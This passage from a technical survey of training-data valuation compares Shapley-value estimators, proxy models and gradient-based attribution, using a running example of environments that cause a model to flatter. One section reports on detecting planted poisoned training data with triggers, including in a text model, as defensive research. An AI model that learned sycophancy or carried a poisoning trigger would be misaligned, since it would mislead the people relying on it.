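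Musco and Witter improved the choice of sets in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024). A leverage score measures how much a single observation can influence a regression. In this regression each observation is a set, and they proved that its leverage score depends only on the set's size. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing every size from 1 to n − 1 equally often, whereas KernelSHAP draws very small and very large sets more often. With their method, Leverage SHAP, on the order of n log n evaluations are enough for a fit close to the best possible.

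A further improvement, which Leverage SHAP shares with newer versions of KernelSHAP, is to train on the complement of every set as well. If players interact only in pairs, then for any set S

$$v(S)-v(N\setminus S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i$$

Interactions between two players cancel, so each pair of runs gives an exact equation for the Shapley values. In the flattery example, A alone scores 0 and its complement, B and C, scores 10. The difference of −10 equals A's Shapley value of 15 minus the combined 25 for B and C. Together with the total of 40, this pair determines A's value, even though A interacts strongly with B. For 100 players, 199 noise-free runs would be enough. Interactions among three or more players still cause errors, but Musco and Witter found that pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tested.

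On the hardest of their eight datasets, with ten evaluations per player, the typical error was 34 percent of the size of the true values for plain KernelSHAP, 15 percent for the library version with pairing and 12 percent for Leverage SHAP. (These figures are square roots of the reported mean squared errors, and size means the square root of the sum of squares.)

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with sample reuse. They fit a model f that predicts a set's score v from its members, using a type of model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. By the linearity axiom, the Shapley values of v are those of f plus those of the remainder, v − f. A reuse estimator then only has to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, which is small if the predictions are good. The group-testing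 example did the same with a constant, 60, where this method subtracts a separate prediction for each set. To keep the estimates unbiased, they fit f on nine tenths of the runs, measure the remainder on the last tenth, and repeat with each tenth held out in turn.

The model f can be a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions. With 40 evaluations per player, the errors over eight datasets were:

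| Estimator | Mean squared relative error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Adjusted with a linear model | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Adjusted with decision trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The tree version probably looks better in these tests than it would for training data. On datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a forest of decision trees, chosen because its true Shapley values could be computed, and a tree-based estimator is good at imitating such a model. The tree version also needs many evaluations to learn from, and Witter and colleagues report that it does worse than KernelSHAP when it has few. At 40 evaluations per player, 100 players would require 4,000 retrainings, so a developer is more likely to have few enough evaluations that a linear fit with paired sets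 is the better choice. Neither paper tested its estimator on retrained models.

### Fewer runs than players

Ordinary regression needs at least about as many retrainings as players. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) need fewer by assuming that only a few players matter. They use the lasso, a regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. If k of the n players have non-zero values, the lasso needs on the order of k log n retrainings.

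How the developer draws the sets determines whether a regression coefficient is a Shapley value or a Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues choose a probability p for each run and include each player independently with that probability. If p is always one half, the coefficient on a player's membership is its Banzhaf value. If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every set size is equally likely, and the coefficient is the Shapley value, provided that the regression codes membership as 1/p for players in the set and −1/(1 − p) for the others, and rescales the result.

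These codes become enormous when p is near 0 or 1, so Lin and colleagues leave out a margin of width ε at each end. They prove that if the utility lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when data is added, this changes the values by at most 4ε + 2√(2ε), measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The bound is loose, because a margin of 0.01 allows an error of 0.32. The lasso penalty also pulls the estimates toward zero, so neither identity holds exactly in a finite sample.

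Lin and colleagues tested the method mostly by planting poisoned examples, which make a model misclassify inputs containing a certain trigger. In one test, the players were 49,970 training images, 20 of them poisoned. With about 2,500 retrainings, the method found 59 percent of the poisoned images, and 95 percent of the images it flagged were poisoned. In another test, the players were 5,025 groups of ImageNet pictures, grouped by web address. With about 740 retrainings, the method found 78 percent of the poisoned groups with no false alarms. To limit false alarms, the method adds fake players whose random membership has no effect on training, and uses their coefficients to estimate how large a coefficient can get by chance.

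For text, the players were 1,000 users who had written a million Amazon reviews, and 11 of them had poisoned data. The method found 97 percent of the poisoned users, but it used about 2,600 runs, more than twice the number of players. The ImageNet and review tests fine-tuned a model that had already seen all the data, instead of training from scratch on each subset. This saves compute but doesn't measure the effect of leaving data out from the beginning.

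The lasso assumes that only a few pieces of training data affect the measured outcome. This is true by design when the outcome is the effect of planted poison, and may be true of a rare behavior that a few environments cause. It probably isn't true of overall performance, since most environments presumably contribute something to it.

*Datamodels* (2022) uses the same kind of regression for prediction. It fits a linear function that predicts a trained model's output on one test example from which training examples are in the subset, then checks the function on new subsets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the predictions matched the measured outputs almost perfectly when the outputs were averaged over 100 trainings per subset. A neural network's output can therefore be close to additive in its training examples.

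That result covers only subsets like those used for fitting, which were random halves of the data, so the coefficients are close to Banzhaf values. A Shapley value also depends on sets containing 5 percent or 95 percent of the players, and a function fitted to halves may be wrong for those. A developer who wants Shapley values has to train on some sets of those sizes too.

### How much noise the reused runs remove

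Reusing runs also averages out run-to-run noise. If each score has noise variance s², T retrainings give every Banzhaf estimate a noise variance of about 4s²/T, since each estimate is the difference between two means of T/2 scores. Permutation sampling gives 2ns²/T, because T retrainings cover only T/n orderings. For 100 players, that is 50 times as large.

Shapley values benefit from reuse almost as much as Banzhaf values do. In the weighted regression with every set size drawn equally often, the noise variance is roughly 2s²/T times the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), or about 10s²/T for 100 players. This is two and a half times the variance for Banzhaf values and a twentieth of the variance for permutation sampling.

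*Data Banzhaf* argues that the Banzhaf value itself tolerates noise better than the Shapley value. It compares values by their safety margin, the smallest disturbance of the utilities that could reverse the order of two players whose effects on utility differ by at least τ, on average, at every set size. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in utility over all 2ⁿ sets of n players. For 20 players, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. A disturbance of 512τ spread evenly over the roughly one million sets changes each utility by τ/2. The Shapley value has a smaller margin because it gives a lot of weight to the few smallest and largest sets, so a smaller disturbance confined to those sets can reverse the order.

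An adversary might produce such a disturbance, but random seeds rarely would. Banzhaf rankings were far more stable across seeds than Shapley rankings in the experiment, but it used permutation sampling to estimate the Shapley values. With 2,000 players, that estimator alone makes the noise variance 1,000 times as large, so the experiment doesn't show whether Banzhaf values are themselves more stable.

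In the paper's search for mislabeled data on three large image datasets, between 16 and 22 percent of the points that Banzhaf values flagged were mislabeled, a little more than for Shapley values. But Shapley values did better on the nine small tabular datasets, averaging 44 percent against 39 percent for Banzhaf values. So the case for the Banzhaf value is strongest when there are thousands of players and the budget is small. For a few dozen large players, a regression estimate of the Shapley value keeps the correct total and most of the noise reduction.

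### Neural networks that predict values

A neural network can also learn to output the values directly. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes a test image and a label and returns a value for every training example. The utility of a subset is the probability that a model trained on it assigns to that label. Training the network requires no true Shapley values, because its loss is the squared error from the regression above, which compares the sum of the predicted values for a random subset with that subset's measured utility. Another approach, stochastic amortization, trains the network on noisy estimates of the values that take little compute. If the estimates are unbiased, their errors tend to cancel out as the network fits many of them.

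Sun and colleagues valued 100 training images at a time, from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, training the network took 4,324 seconds, while Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley took 33,228. Removing the ten highest-valued images and retraining raised the loss on the test image to 4.5, compared with 1.1 when Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley chose the images.

The comparison favors the network, though, because Sun and colleagues computed the older method's values for accuracy on the whole test set but judged them on individual test images. The evaluation is also undemanding. A variant of their own method that gives every image of the same class the same value reached a loss of 6.9, though the full method's loss was lower. With ten images per class, a predictor can do well by learning that a picture of a cat depends on the other pictures of cats. Sun and colleagues didn't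 compare any of the predicted values with exact ones.

The network's main advantage is that it can value the data for a new test image without further retraining. But a developer who keeps the models trained on random subsets can do this too, by running each saved model on the new image and repeating the regression, as Lin and colleagues do. Such a network saves more work when there are many test cases or many players to learn from, and a developer who wants to explain one behavior with a few dozen environments has neither. Sun and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They say the obstacles to going further are the computation needed to retrain large generative models and the choice of a suitable utility function.

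## Replacing the model with a cheaper one: nearest neighbors, kernels and small models

Reusing runs reduces the number of retrainings, but each one still requires training the real model on a subset of the data. A developer can instead measure each subset's utility with a proxy model, a simpler learner that needs less compute. If the proxy needs little enough, the developer can measure thousands of subsets, and for nearest-neighbor classifiers a formula gives the exact Shapley values without measuring any. These values describe the proxy, so they are useful only if the real model responds to its training data in much the same way.

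### Exact values for a nearest-neighbor classifier

A K-nearest-neighbor classifier does no training. It stores the labeled examples, and when it gets a new input, it finds the K stored examples closest to that input and predicts from their labels. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, used this simplicity to compute Shapley values, a method that researchers now call KNN-Shapley. For one test example, the utility is the share of the K nearest neighbors with the correct label:

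$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)}c_k(S)$$

where c_k(S) is 1 if the kth closest example in S has the correct label and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm sorts all n training examples by distance from the test example, nearest first. Let c_i be 1 if the ith example in this list has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The farthest example gets the value c_n/max(K, n). The algorithm then works inward, computing each value from the one just beyond it:

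$$\phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The last factor is the probability that a training set contains fewer than K of the i − 1 examples that are closer than both example i and example i + 1. Replacing example i + 1 with example i can change the set's utility only if this condition holds. In a random order, the number of closer examples that join before a given player is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to i − 1, so it is below K with probability min(K, i)/i.

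With K = 1 and three training examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are correct, wrong and correct, the third example gets a value of 1/3. The second gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the first gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, the utility of the full set. The second example lowers the utility only when it joins after the third and before the first, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The third raises the utility only when it joins first, which happens in two of the six. Leave-one-out would give the first example 1 and the other two 0, because removing either of those two doesn't change the utility.

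Sorting takes most of the time, so computing the values of all n examples takes on the order of n log n steps. The linearity axiom lets the developer handle a whole test set by repeating the calculation for each test example and adding up the results. In 2019, Jia and colleagues ran the method on as many as 10 million examples. It was up to a thousand times as fast as permutation sampling with the same classifier. A version that finds approximate neighbors by hashing was 4.6 times as fast as the original method on the largest dataset.

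The original utility divides the number of neighbors with the correct label by K, even when a set has fewer than K examples. With K = 5, two examples with the correct label score only 0.4, although a classifier trained on them would always predict that label. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, instead divide by the number of neighbors available and give the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. This soft-label version takes about the same time to compute and detected mislabeled data better on most of their datasets.

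The original method also counts all K neighbors equally. If closer neighbors count more, the 2019 algorithm needs on the order of nᴷ steps. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* reduces this to n² by scoring the predicted class instead of the classifier's confidence, and by rounding the weights to a limited number of levels. Its values are better than the unweighted ones at distinguishing good data from bad.

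A third version deals with privacy. A record's value depends on the other records, so a person who learns the value can sometimes infer whether someone else's record is in the dataset. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that could distinguish a case with the record from one without it up to 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper's alternative uses every neighbor within a fixed distance. It takes time proportional to n and depends on the other records only through three counts, to which the data holder can add random noise. Without the noise, it performs about as well as the original.

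None of these fast formulas applies when each player is a whole dataset. For M owners with several examples each, the exact algorithm takes on the order of Mᴷ steps. Adding up the values of an owner's examples doesn't give the owner's Shapley value. For example, if one owner has the first two examples above and another has the third, either owner's data alone gives the correct prediction. Each owner therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the sums would be 2/3 and 1/3.

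### What the nearest-neighbor proxy discards

Distances between raw images or texts are a poor measure of similarity, so researchers usually measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a pretrained network represents its inputs. The values then describe a nearest-neighbor classifier on embeddings that don't change with the training set, so an example gets no credit for any new feature it would teach the real model. The utility requires a correct label for each test input, so it doesn't apply to freely generated text. The classifier also isn't trained through a sequence of updates, so the values can't reflect the order of training.

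Under the original utility, two datasets together can also never score more than the sum of their separate scores, because any example among the K nearest in the combined data is also among the K nearest in its own dataset. This utility therefore cannot reproduce the flattery example, where environments A and B score 0 separately and 30 together, with any choice of embeddings.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, tested whether KNN-Shapley values are useful for other models. In one experiment, they valued 1,000 handwritten digits from one dataset by how much each helped to classify digits from another. They then discarded every example without a positive value and retrained a logistic regression model on the rest. Accuracy rose from 31.7 to 47.0 percent. It rose to 44.9 percent with Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, which retrains the real model, and fell to 29.4 percent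 with leave-one-out. When the two datasets were swapped, accuracy rose from 23.4 to 29.8 percent with KNN-Shapley and to 29.6 percent with Truncated Monte Carlo.

On census data with a small neural network, the retraining method chose slightly better examples than KNN-Shapley. For images, changing the network that produced the embeddings made little difference. Like other removal and selection tests, these tests don't show that the values are the right size. Wu and colleagues could run the retraining method only with simple models and up to about a thousand examples, so they couldn't compare the two methods on the large datasets where the proxy saves the most computation.

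### Kernel regression in place of fine-tuning

A proxy can be closer to the real model if it uses the model's own gradients. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreeShap, which replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression. A kernel measures how similar two examples are, and kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by combining the training labels according to those similarities.

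FreeShap takes the gradient of the pretrained model's outputs on each example, which describes how the outputs would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The similarity of two examples is the inner product of their gradients. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the outputs change almost linearly with them, and kernel regression gives nearly the same predictions as fine-tuning. For a training subset S with labels Y, the prediction for an input x is

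$$f_S(x)=K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,Y$$

where K(x, S) contains the similarities between x and the training examples and K(S, S) contains the similarities among the training examples.

These similarities depend only on the pretrained model, so FreeShap computes them once for the full dataset. It then uses truncated permutation sampling, solving the equation for each subset instead of fine-tuning a model.

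Wang and colleagues compared the results with permutation sampling that actually fine-tuned the language model BERT. They used 500 training examples from each of four text-classification datasets and compared the values of 50 randomly chosen examples, in three trials. They also tested G-Shapley, a method from Ghorbani and Zou that trains for only one pass through the data. The rank correlations with the fine-tuning values were:

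| Dataset | Task | FreeShap | G-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| MR | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.72 | 0.36 |

This is more informative than a removal test because it compares the proxy's Shapley values with the language model's. The true agreement may be higher, because the fine-tuning values contain sampling error and run-to-run noise. Still, a rank correlation of 0.6 leaves many examples in the wrong order.

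In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets from the same source and computed its FreeShap value in each. Depending on the dataset and its size, 18 to 66 percent of the examples had values that did not all share the same sign. Whether an example counts as helpful or harmful therefore often depends on the other examples in the set.

When Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-valued examples first and retrained, accuracy improved on three of the four datasets. Selecting the highest-valued examples gave mixed results. On MR, training BERT on the highest-valued 2 percent of examples improved its accuracy by 19.5 percentage points over no training, about the same as training on a random 2 percent. The highest-valued 10 percent improved it by 22.2 points, compared with 15.3 for a random 10 percent.

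Tian and colleagues offer a better way to select data with such values. KNN-Shapley and FreeShap can both give a training example a separate value for each test example. Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, combines these separate values with a concave function, so that more help on a test example counts for less if the chosen data already covers it. NASH can therefore avoid filling a training set with duplicates.

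Wang and colleagues also applied FreeShap to Llama 2, fine-tuning it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They found mislabeled examples earlier with FreeShap's values than with competing methods, but did not compare those values with Shapley values from fine-tuning at that scale. All the tasks were classification, and they describe extending the method to text generation as difficult. One obstacle is the size of the kernel, which has a row for every combination of example and class, so 5,000 examples with two classes need 10,000 rows. Treating each of 50,000 possible next tokens as a class would require 250 million rows for the same examples, and that covers only a single position in the text.

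### Small classifiers and clusters

A simpler proxy is a small classifier trained on the language model's internal representations of the text. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (Schoch, Mishra and Ji, 2023) computes Shapley values for such a classifier on samples of the training set, combines them, and uses them to choose data for fine-tuning the full model. With BERT-type models on standard language-understanding tasks, this selected better data than existing methods, and fine-tuning on the selected data could give better results than using the full set. Measuring the utilities requires retraining only the small classifier, but as with nearest neighbors, the representations don't change with the training subset.

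*SHED* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the real model but reduced the number of players. It grouped about 100,000 examples from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, into 3,000 clusters of similar texts and chose the example nearest the center of each cluster to represent it. It then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the representatives, removed 60, fine-tuned again, and continued until none were left. Each removed representative received one sixtieth of the change in accuracy, and every example in a cluster took its representative's score. Ten passes required about 500 fine-tuning runs of one epoch each. *SHED* did the same with 70,000 examples from WizardLM, a set of instructions and responses.

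The resulting selections matched or outperformed the full datasets with 10 percent of the data, and they also worked for other language models. But the scores are probably inaccurate, because each measured change is the joint effect of removing 60 representatives. Even if the utility were additive, there were no run-to-run noise and every pass removed the representatives in a new random order, the correlation between the scores after ten passes and the true values would be only about 1/√(1 + 59/10), or 0.38.

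One of the two selection rules barely uses the scores. It draws from each cluster with probability proportional to the exponential of the cluster's score. If removing a group lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, its clusters would each score 5/60, and the rule would be only 9 percent more likely to draw from one of them than from a cluster with a score of zero. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the clustering, which spreads the selection over different kinds of text. The MMLU evaluation was also somewhat favorable to the method, because He and colleagues computed the scores on a tenth of the test questions.

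### Combining models trained on single sources

In preference optimization, a developer can estimate the utility of every subset of data sources from models that each trained on a single source. This type of post-training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Common versions, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), raise the probability of the preferred response, relative to a reference model, more than that of the rejected one. The reference is usually the language model from before this training.

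Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, consider training on one source after another, with the current model as the reference at each stage. They prove that, if every stage reaches a unique exact optimum, each source changes the difference in log-probability between two responses by a fixed amount, whichever sources came before. The model for any subset S therefore satisfies

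$$\log\pi_S(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\left[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\right]+\text{constant}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π_i is the model trained only on source i, and the constant depends on the prompt x but not on the response y. With nine sources, this takes nine training runs instead of 511. The developer still has to calculate 512 utilities, but needs only the saved models for this.

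The utility need not be additive even though the log-probabilities are. Suppose a flattering reply's log-probability is 1.5 lower than an honest reply's, and sources A and B each raise it by 1 relative to the honest reply's. Neither source alone makes the flattering reply more likely than the honest one, but the two together do. This method can therefore represent an interaction that the nearest-neighbor utility cannot, though it still can't represent one in which training on A changes what the model learns from B.

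The values also describe sequential training, which can differ from training on all the data at once. Suppose that two sources contain identical preferences. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. Training on the combined data produces this gap once, but training on one source and then the other produces it twice, because the second stage's reference model already has the first gap. A developer who relies on these values but mixes all the preference data in one run would therefore overestimate what the duplicate adds.

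Real training doesn't reach an exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on models from four families: SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5. They divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, into nine sources and trained models on subsets of three, six and nine sources, one source after another, in three orders per subset. For every pair of test responses, they compared the predicted difference in log-probability with the trained model's. The average error was at most twice the average disagreement between two runs that differed only in their random seed, and changing the order of the sources had an effect of similar size.

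The agreement is good for so few trainings, but the error could still bias the Shapley values because an error in the formula may be in the same direction every time, whereas random seed differences average out over repeated runs. Tamine and colleagues checked the log-probabilities but did not compare the final Shapley values with those from 511 trained models.

To compute the values, they generated a fixed set of candidate responses for each prompt, used the formula to find the most likely one under each subset's model, and scored it with three reward models. The values were broadly consistent across the reward models, and several sources had values near zero. The method can't generate new responses from a subset's model, because the formula applies to complete responses and doesn't give the probability of the next token. It could therefore measure how often a flattering reply is the most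 likely one in a fixed set, but not how often a model would produce flattery in conversation.

### Whether data affects small and large models alike

Another option is to train a smaller model of the same kind. It still learns features, generates outputs and depends on the order of training, which are the main things the other proxies leave out. However, the effect of the data may change with model size.

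*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four from data-selection methods. For each model size, the paper measured the loss (the error in predicting text) on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model were generally highly correlated with those of the largest model, although it used 175 times less training compute. The losses of a 40-million-parameter model, trained with 370 times less compute, matched this pattern well on four test sets but less well on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

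On the commonsense test HellaSwag, a small model's loss predicted which datasets would help the large model, even when the small model answered no better than chance. A developer may therefore be able to measure a gradual change in a small model's probabilities before the model shows the behavior itself.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution scores for individual training images, using the gradient-based method TRAK. On ImageNet, scores from image classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller than the target had an LDS of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. The smaller models' scores were therefore nearly as accurate as the target's, but both predicted the results of retraining poorly. For choosing language-model training data, the benefit began to fall once the proxy's compute was reduced to about a quarter of the target's.

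High correlations between losses are encouraging for Shapley values, with two qualifications. First, the shape of the relationship matters. If the large model's utility were an exact straight-line function of the small model's, its Shapley values would be the small model's values multiplied by the slope. A curved relationship could rank every subset correctly and still give different values, as the 20 percent threshold did in the flattery example. Second, a marginal contribution is a difference between two losses, and it can be smaller than the error in predicting it. Suppose ten datasets have losses that typically differ by 0.5, and the small model predicts each loss to within about 0.02. The correlation would be above 0.99, but if adding one more dataset to a large mixture changes the loss by 0.01, the error in the predicted change would be about 0.03, three times the effect.

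Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that even the ranking of whole datasets can depend on the training settings. They compared 23 pretraining datasets, some of them close variants of one another, in more than 20,000 training runs. Their largest models had 1 billion parameters, and they tuned the large models' settings separately for each dataset, as developers usually do. In one case, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset.

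At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models with 70 million to 125 million parameters and a larger GPT-2 model was below 0.75. When Wang and colleagues lowered the small models' learning rate below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. They recommend rates of about one tenth to one hundredth of the usual value. Their explanation starts from the change in test loss after one update:

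$$\Delta\ell\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{test}}\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the training data, g_test is the gradient on the test data and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The second term can reverse a ranking, but it shrinks faster than the first as η falls.

This remedy has a drawback for Shapley values. The gradient g is an average over the training examples, so the first term is a sum of each example's separate effect, while the second contains products of different examples' gradients. Reducing the learning rate therefore suppresses interactions along with the unwanted reversals. A small model trained this way may be a good guide to which dataset is best overall, but it could completely miss the interaction between a pair like A and B.

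Both studies concern pretraining on fixed text, so they only indirectly support using small-scale runs to value reinforcement-learning environments. In reinforcement learning, a small model would also generate different rollouts from a large one. A developer who used small-scale runs this way would need to check a few of the suspected interactions at the usual learning rate and on the large model.

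## Gradient scores from a trained model

A proxy model makes each subset's utility easier to measure, but the developer still has to measure many subsets. Gradient methods start from the real model, usually after a single training run, and estimate how its loss on validation data would have changed if one training example had been weighted slightly less.

They build on the first term of the earlier formula for how one update changes the test loss. For an update on example i alone, with learning rate η, the validation loss changes by about

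$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i$$

The example therefore helps when its gradient, g_i, points in a similar direction to the validation gradient, g_val. This is a first-order estimate, so it treats the loss as a straight line over the step. It covers only one step, and the methods differ mainly in how they extend it to a whole training run.

### Gradient Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou proposed Gradient Shapley alongside Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, and it also samples random orderings. For each ordering, the algorithm starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on each example in turn:

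$$\theta_j=\theta_{j-1}-\alpha\,\nabla L(\pi_j;\theta_{j-1})$$

Here π_j is the jth example in the ordering and α is the learning rate. The change in the model's score after each step counts as the marginal contribution of the example used in that step. Each ordering takes one pass through the data instead of n separate training runs, so 500 orderings of 1,000 examples need 500 short runs instead of up to 500,000 full ones. The algorithm also has to score the model after every step, which for a language model could take more compute than the training.

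Unlike the other methods in this section, Gradient Shapley can give credit for interactions, because it measures each example's effect after the model has trained on many different sets of other examples. But the values are for a model trained on each example only once, and an example's value is lowered if training on it makes the model forget what it learned from earlier ones.

The method's correlation with Truncated Monte Carlo values was 0.90 to 0.97 for logistic regression on synthetic data and 0.7 to 0.88 for a small neural network. The correlation fell to 0.62 on clothing images and 0.57 on photographs of flowers. On BERT, the method was less accurate than FreeShap.

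### Influence functions

Influence functions need only one trained model and no random orderings. Frank Hampel developed them for statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Suppose that training has found the weights that minimize the average loss on n examples. Removing an example moves this minimum, and the distance depends on the example's gradient and on the curvature of the loss, because the same push moves the minimum further in a flat direction than in a steep one. The validation loss changes by about

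$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance from the weight to each number. The best weight is the mean, 4. The gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2. With 1,000 numbers, the prediction for removing one of them would be only 0.1 percent too small. But if the developer removed half of them together, the mean would move twice as far as the sum of the predictions. The LDS would not reveal this error, because the predictions would still rank all such halves correctly.

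The main obstacle for language models is the Hessian, which has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC also corrects the size of the curvature in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

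The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a neural network before then. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions. Researchers usually add a constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that such fixes move the result away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to estimate.

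### TracIn, TRAK and LoGra

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian. It adds up the one-step estimates at checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(i)=\sum_t \eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)\cdot g_i(\theta_t)$$

This takes one training run and one gradient per example at each checkpoint. Computing the gradients at one checkpoint takes about as much compute as one pass through the training data, so ten checkpoints need about ten passes. The sum treats each step's effect as lasting unchanged until the end of training. An idealized version that uses every step equals a first-order Shapley value, which the next section explains. Many studies use only the final checkpoint, which reduces the method to comparing two gradients.

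TRAK compresses the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix P, which turns billions of numbers into a few thousand, and then applies the influence formula to the compressed versions:

$$(Pg_{\text{val}})^{\top}(PHP^{\top})^{-1}(Pg_i)$$

A random projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. For two gradients of length 1 at right angles, projecting to 4,096 dimensions gives a typical error of about 0.016. TRAK usually averages the scores over several trained models or checkpoints, and each requires another gradient for every example.

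The matrix P is itself a problem for large models. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 dimensions, it would take up 128 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoid this with a method called LoGra. In most layers, the gradient is a sum over tokens of the product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input x_t and the gradient at its output, δ_t. LoGra projects each of these vectors before multiplying them:

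$$Pg=\sum_t (P_{\text{in}}x_t)\otimes(P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)$$

The two smaller projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, and the software never has to construct the full gradient. The developer needs one trained model, stores the compressed gradients once, and compares them with the gradient of each new validation text.

Choe and colleagues applied LoGra to Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to score this data for 256 test texts. LoGra made the comparisons about 6,500 times as fast, using 3.5 terabytes of storage, but this speedup excludes the initial pass through the data. At the reported speeds, computing and storing the gradients takes about 59 GPU-hours and the comparisons take less than two, so LoGra is closer to 200 times as fast overall for 256 texts.

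The accuracy of LoGra at this scale is less certain. Choe and colleagues compared its scores with the results of retraining only for small models, the largest of which was GPT-2. In those tests, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods. For the larger models, they checked whether the top-ranked texts resembled the model's output. Raw influence scores often rank texts with unusually large gradients at the top, so the researchers divided each score by a measure of the text's influence on itself. This can improve a ranking, but the sum of the adjusted scores no longer estimates the effect of removing a group of texts.

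### Why the scores are not Shapley values

Influence functions, TRAK and LoGra estimate the effect of a small change to the full training set, and researchers usually use TracIn for the same purpose. These methods therefore approximate leave-one-out values. In the flattery example, suppose the developer can give each environment a weight between 0 and 1, and the flattery rate is 30ab + 10c, where a, b and c are the weights of A, B and C. This formula matches the measured rate whenever every weight is 0 or 1. When every weight is 1, the rate rises by 30 points per unit of a, 30 per unit of b and 10 per unit of c, which are the leave-one-out values.

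The slopes are 15, 15 and 10 when all three weights are one half, and 0, 0 and 10 when all three are zero. The average slopes as the weights rise together from 0 to 1 are 15, 15 and 10, which are the Shapley values. For any utility, averaging the slopes this way gives the Shapley values if a player's weight is the probability of including it. A gradient score from the final model uses only the slope where all the weights are 1.

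If the utility is additive, the slopes are the same everywhere and the two calculations agree. Otherwise they agree only when the interactions cancel out. The error can go in either direction. If A and B contained the same material, and either alone produced the 30 points, leave-one-out would give both zero, while each would have a Shapley value of 15.

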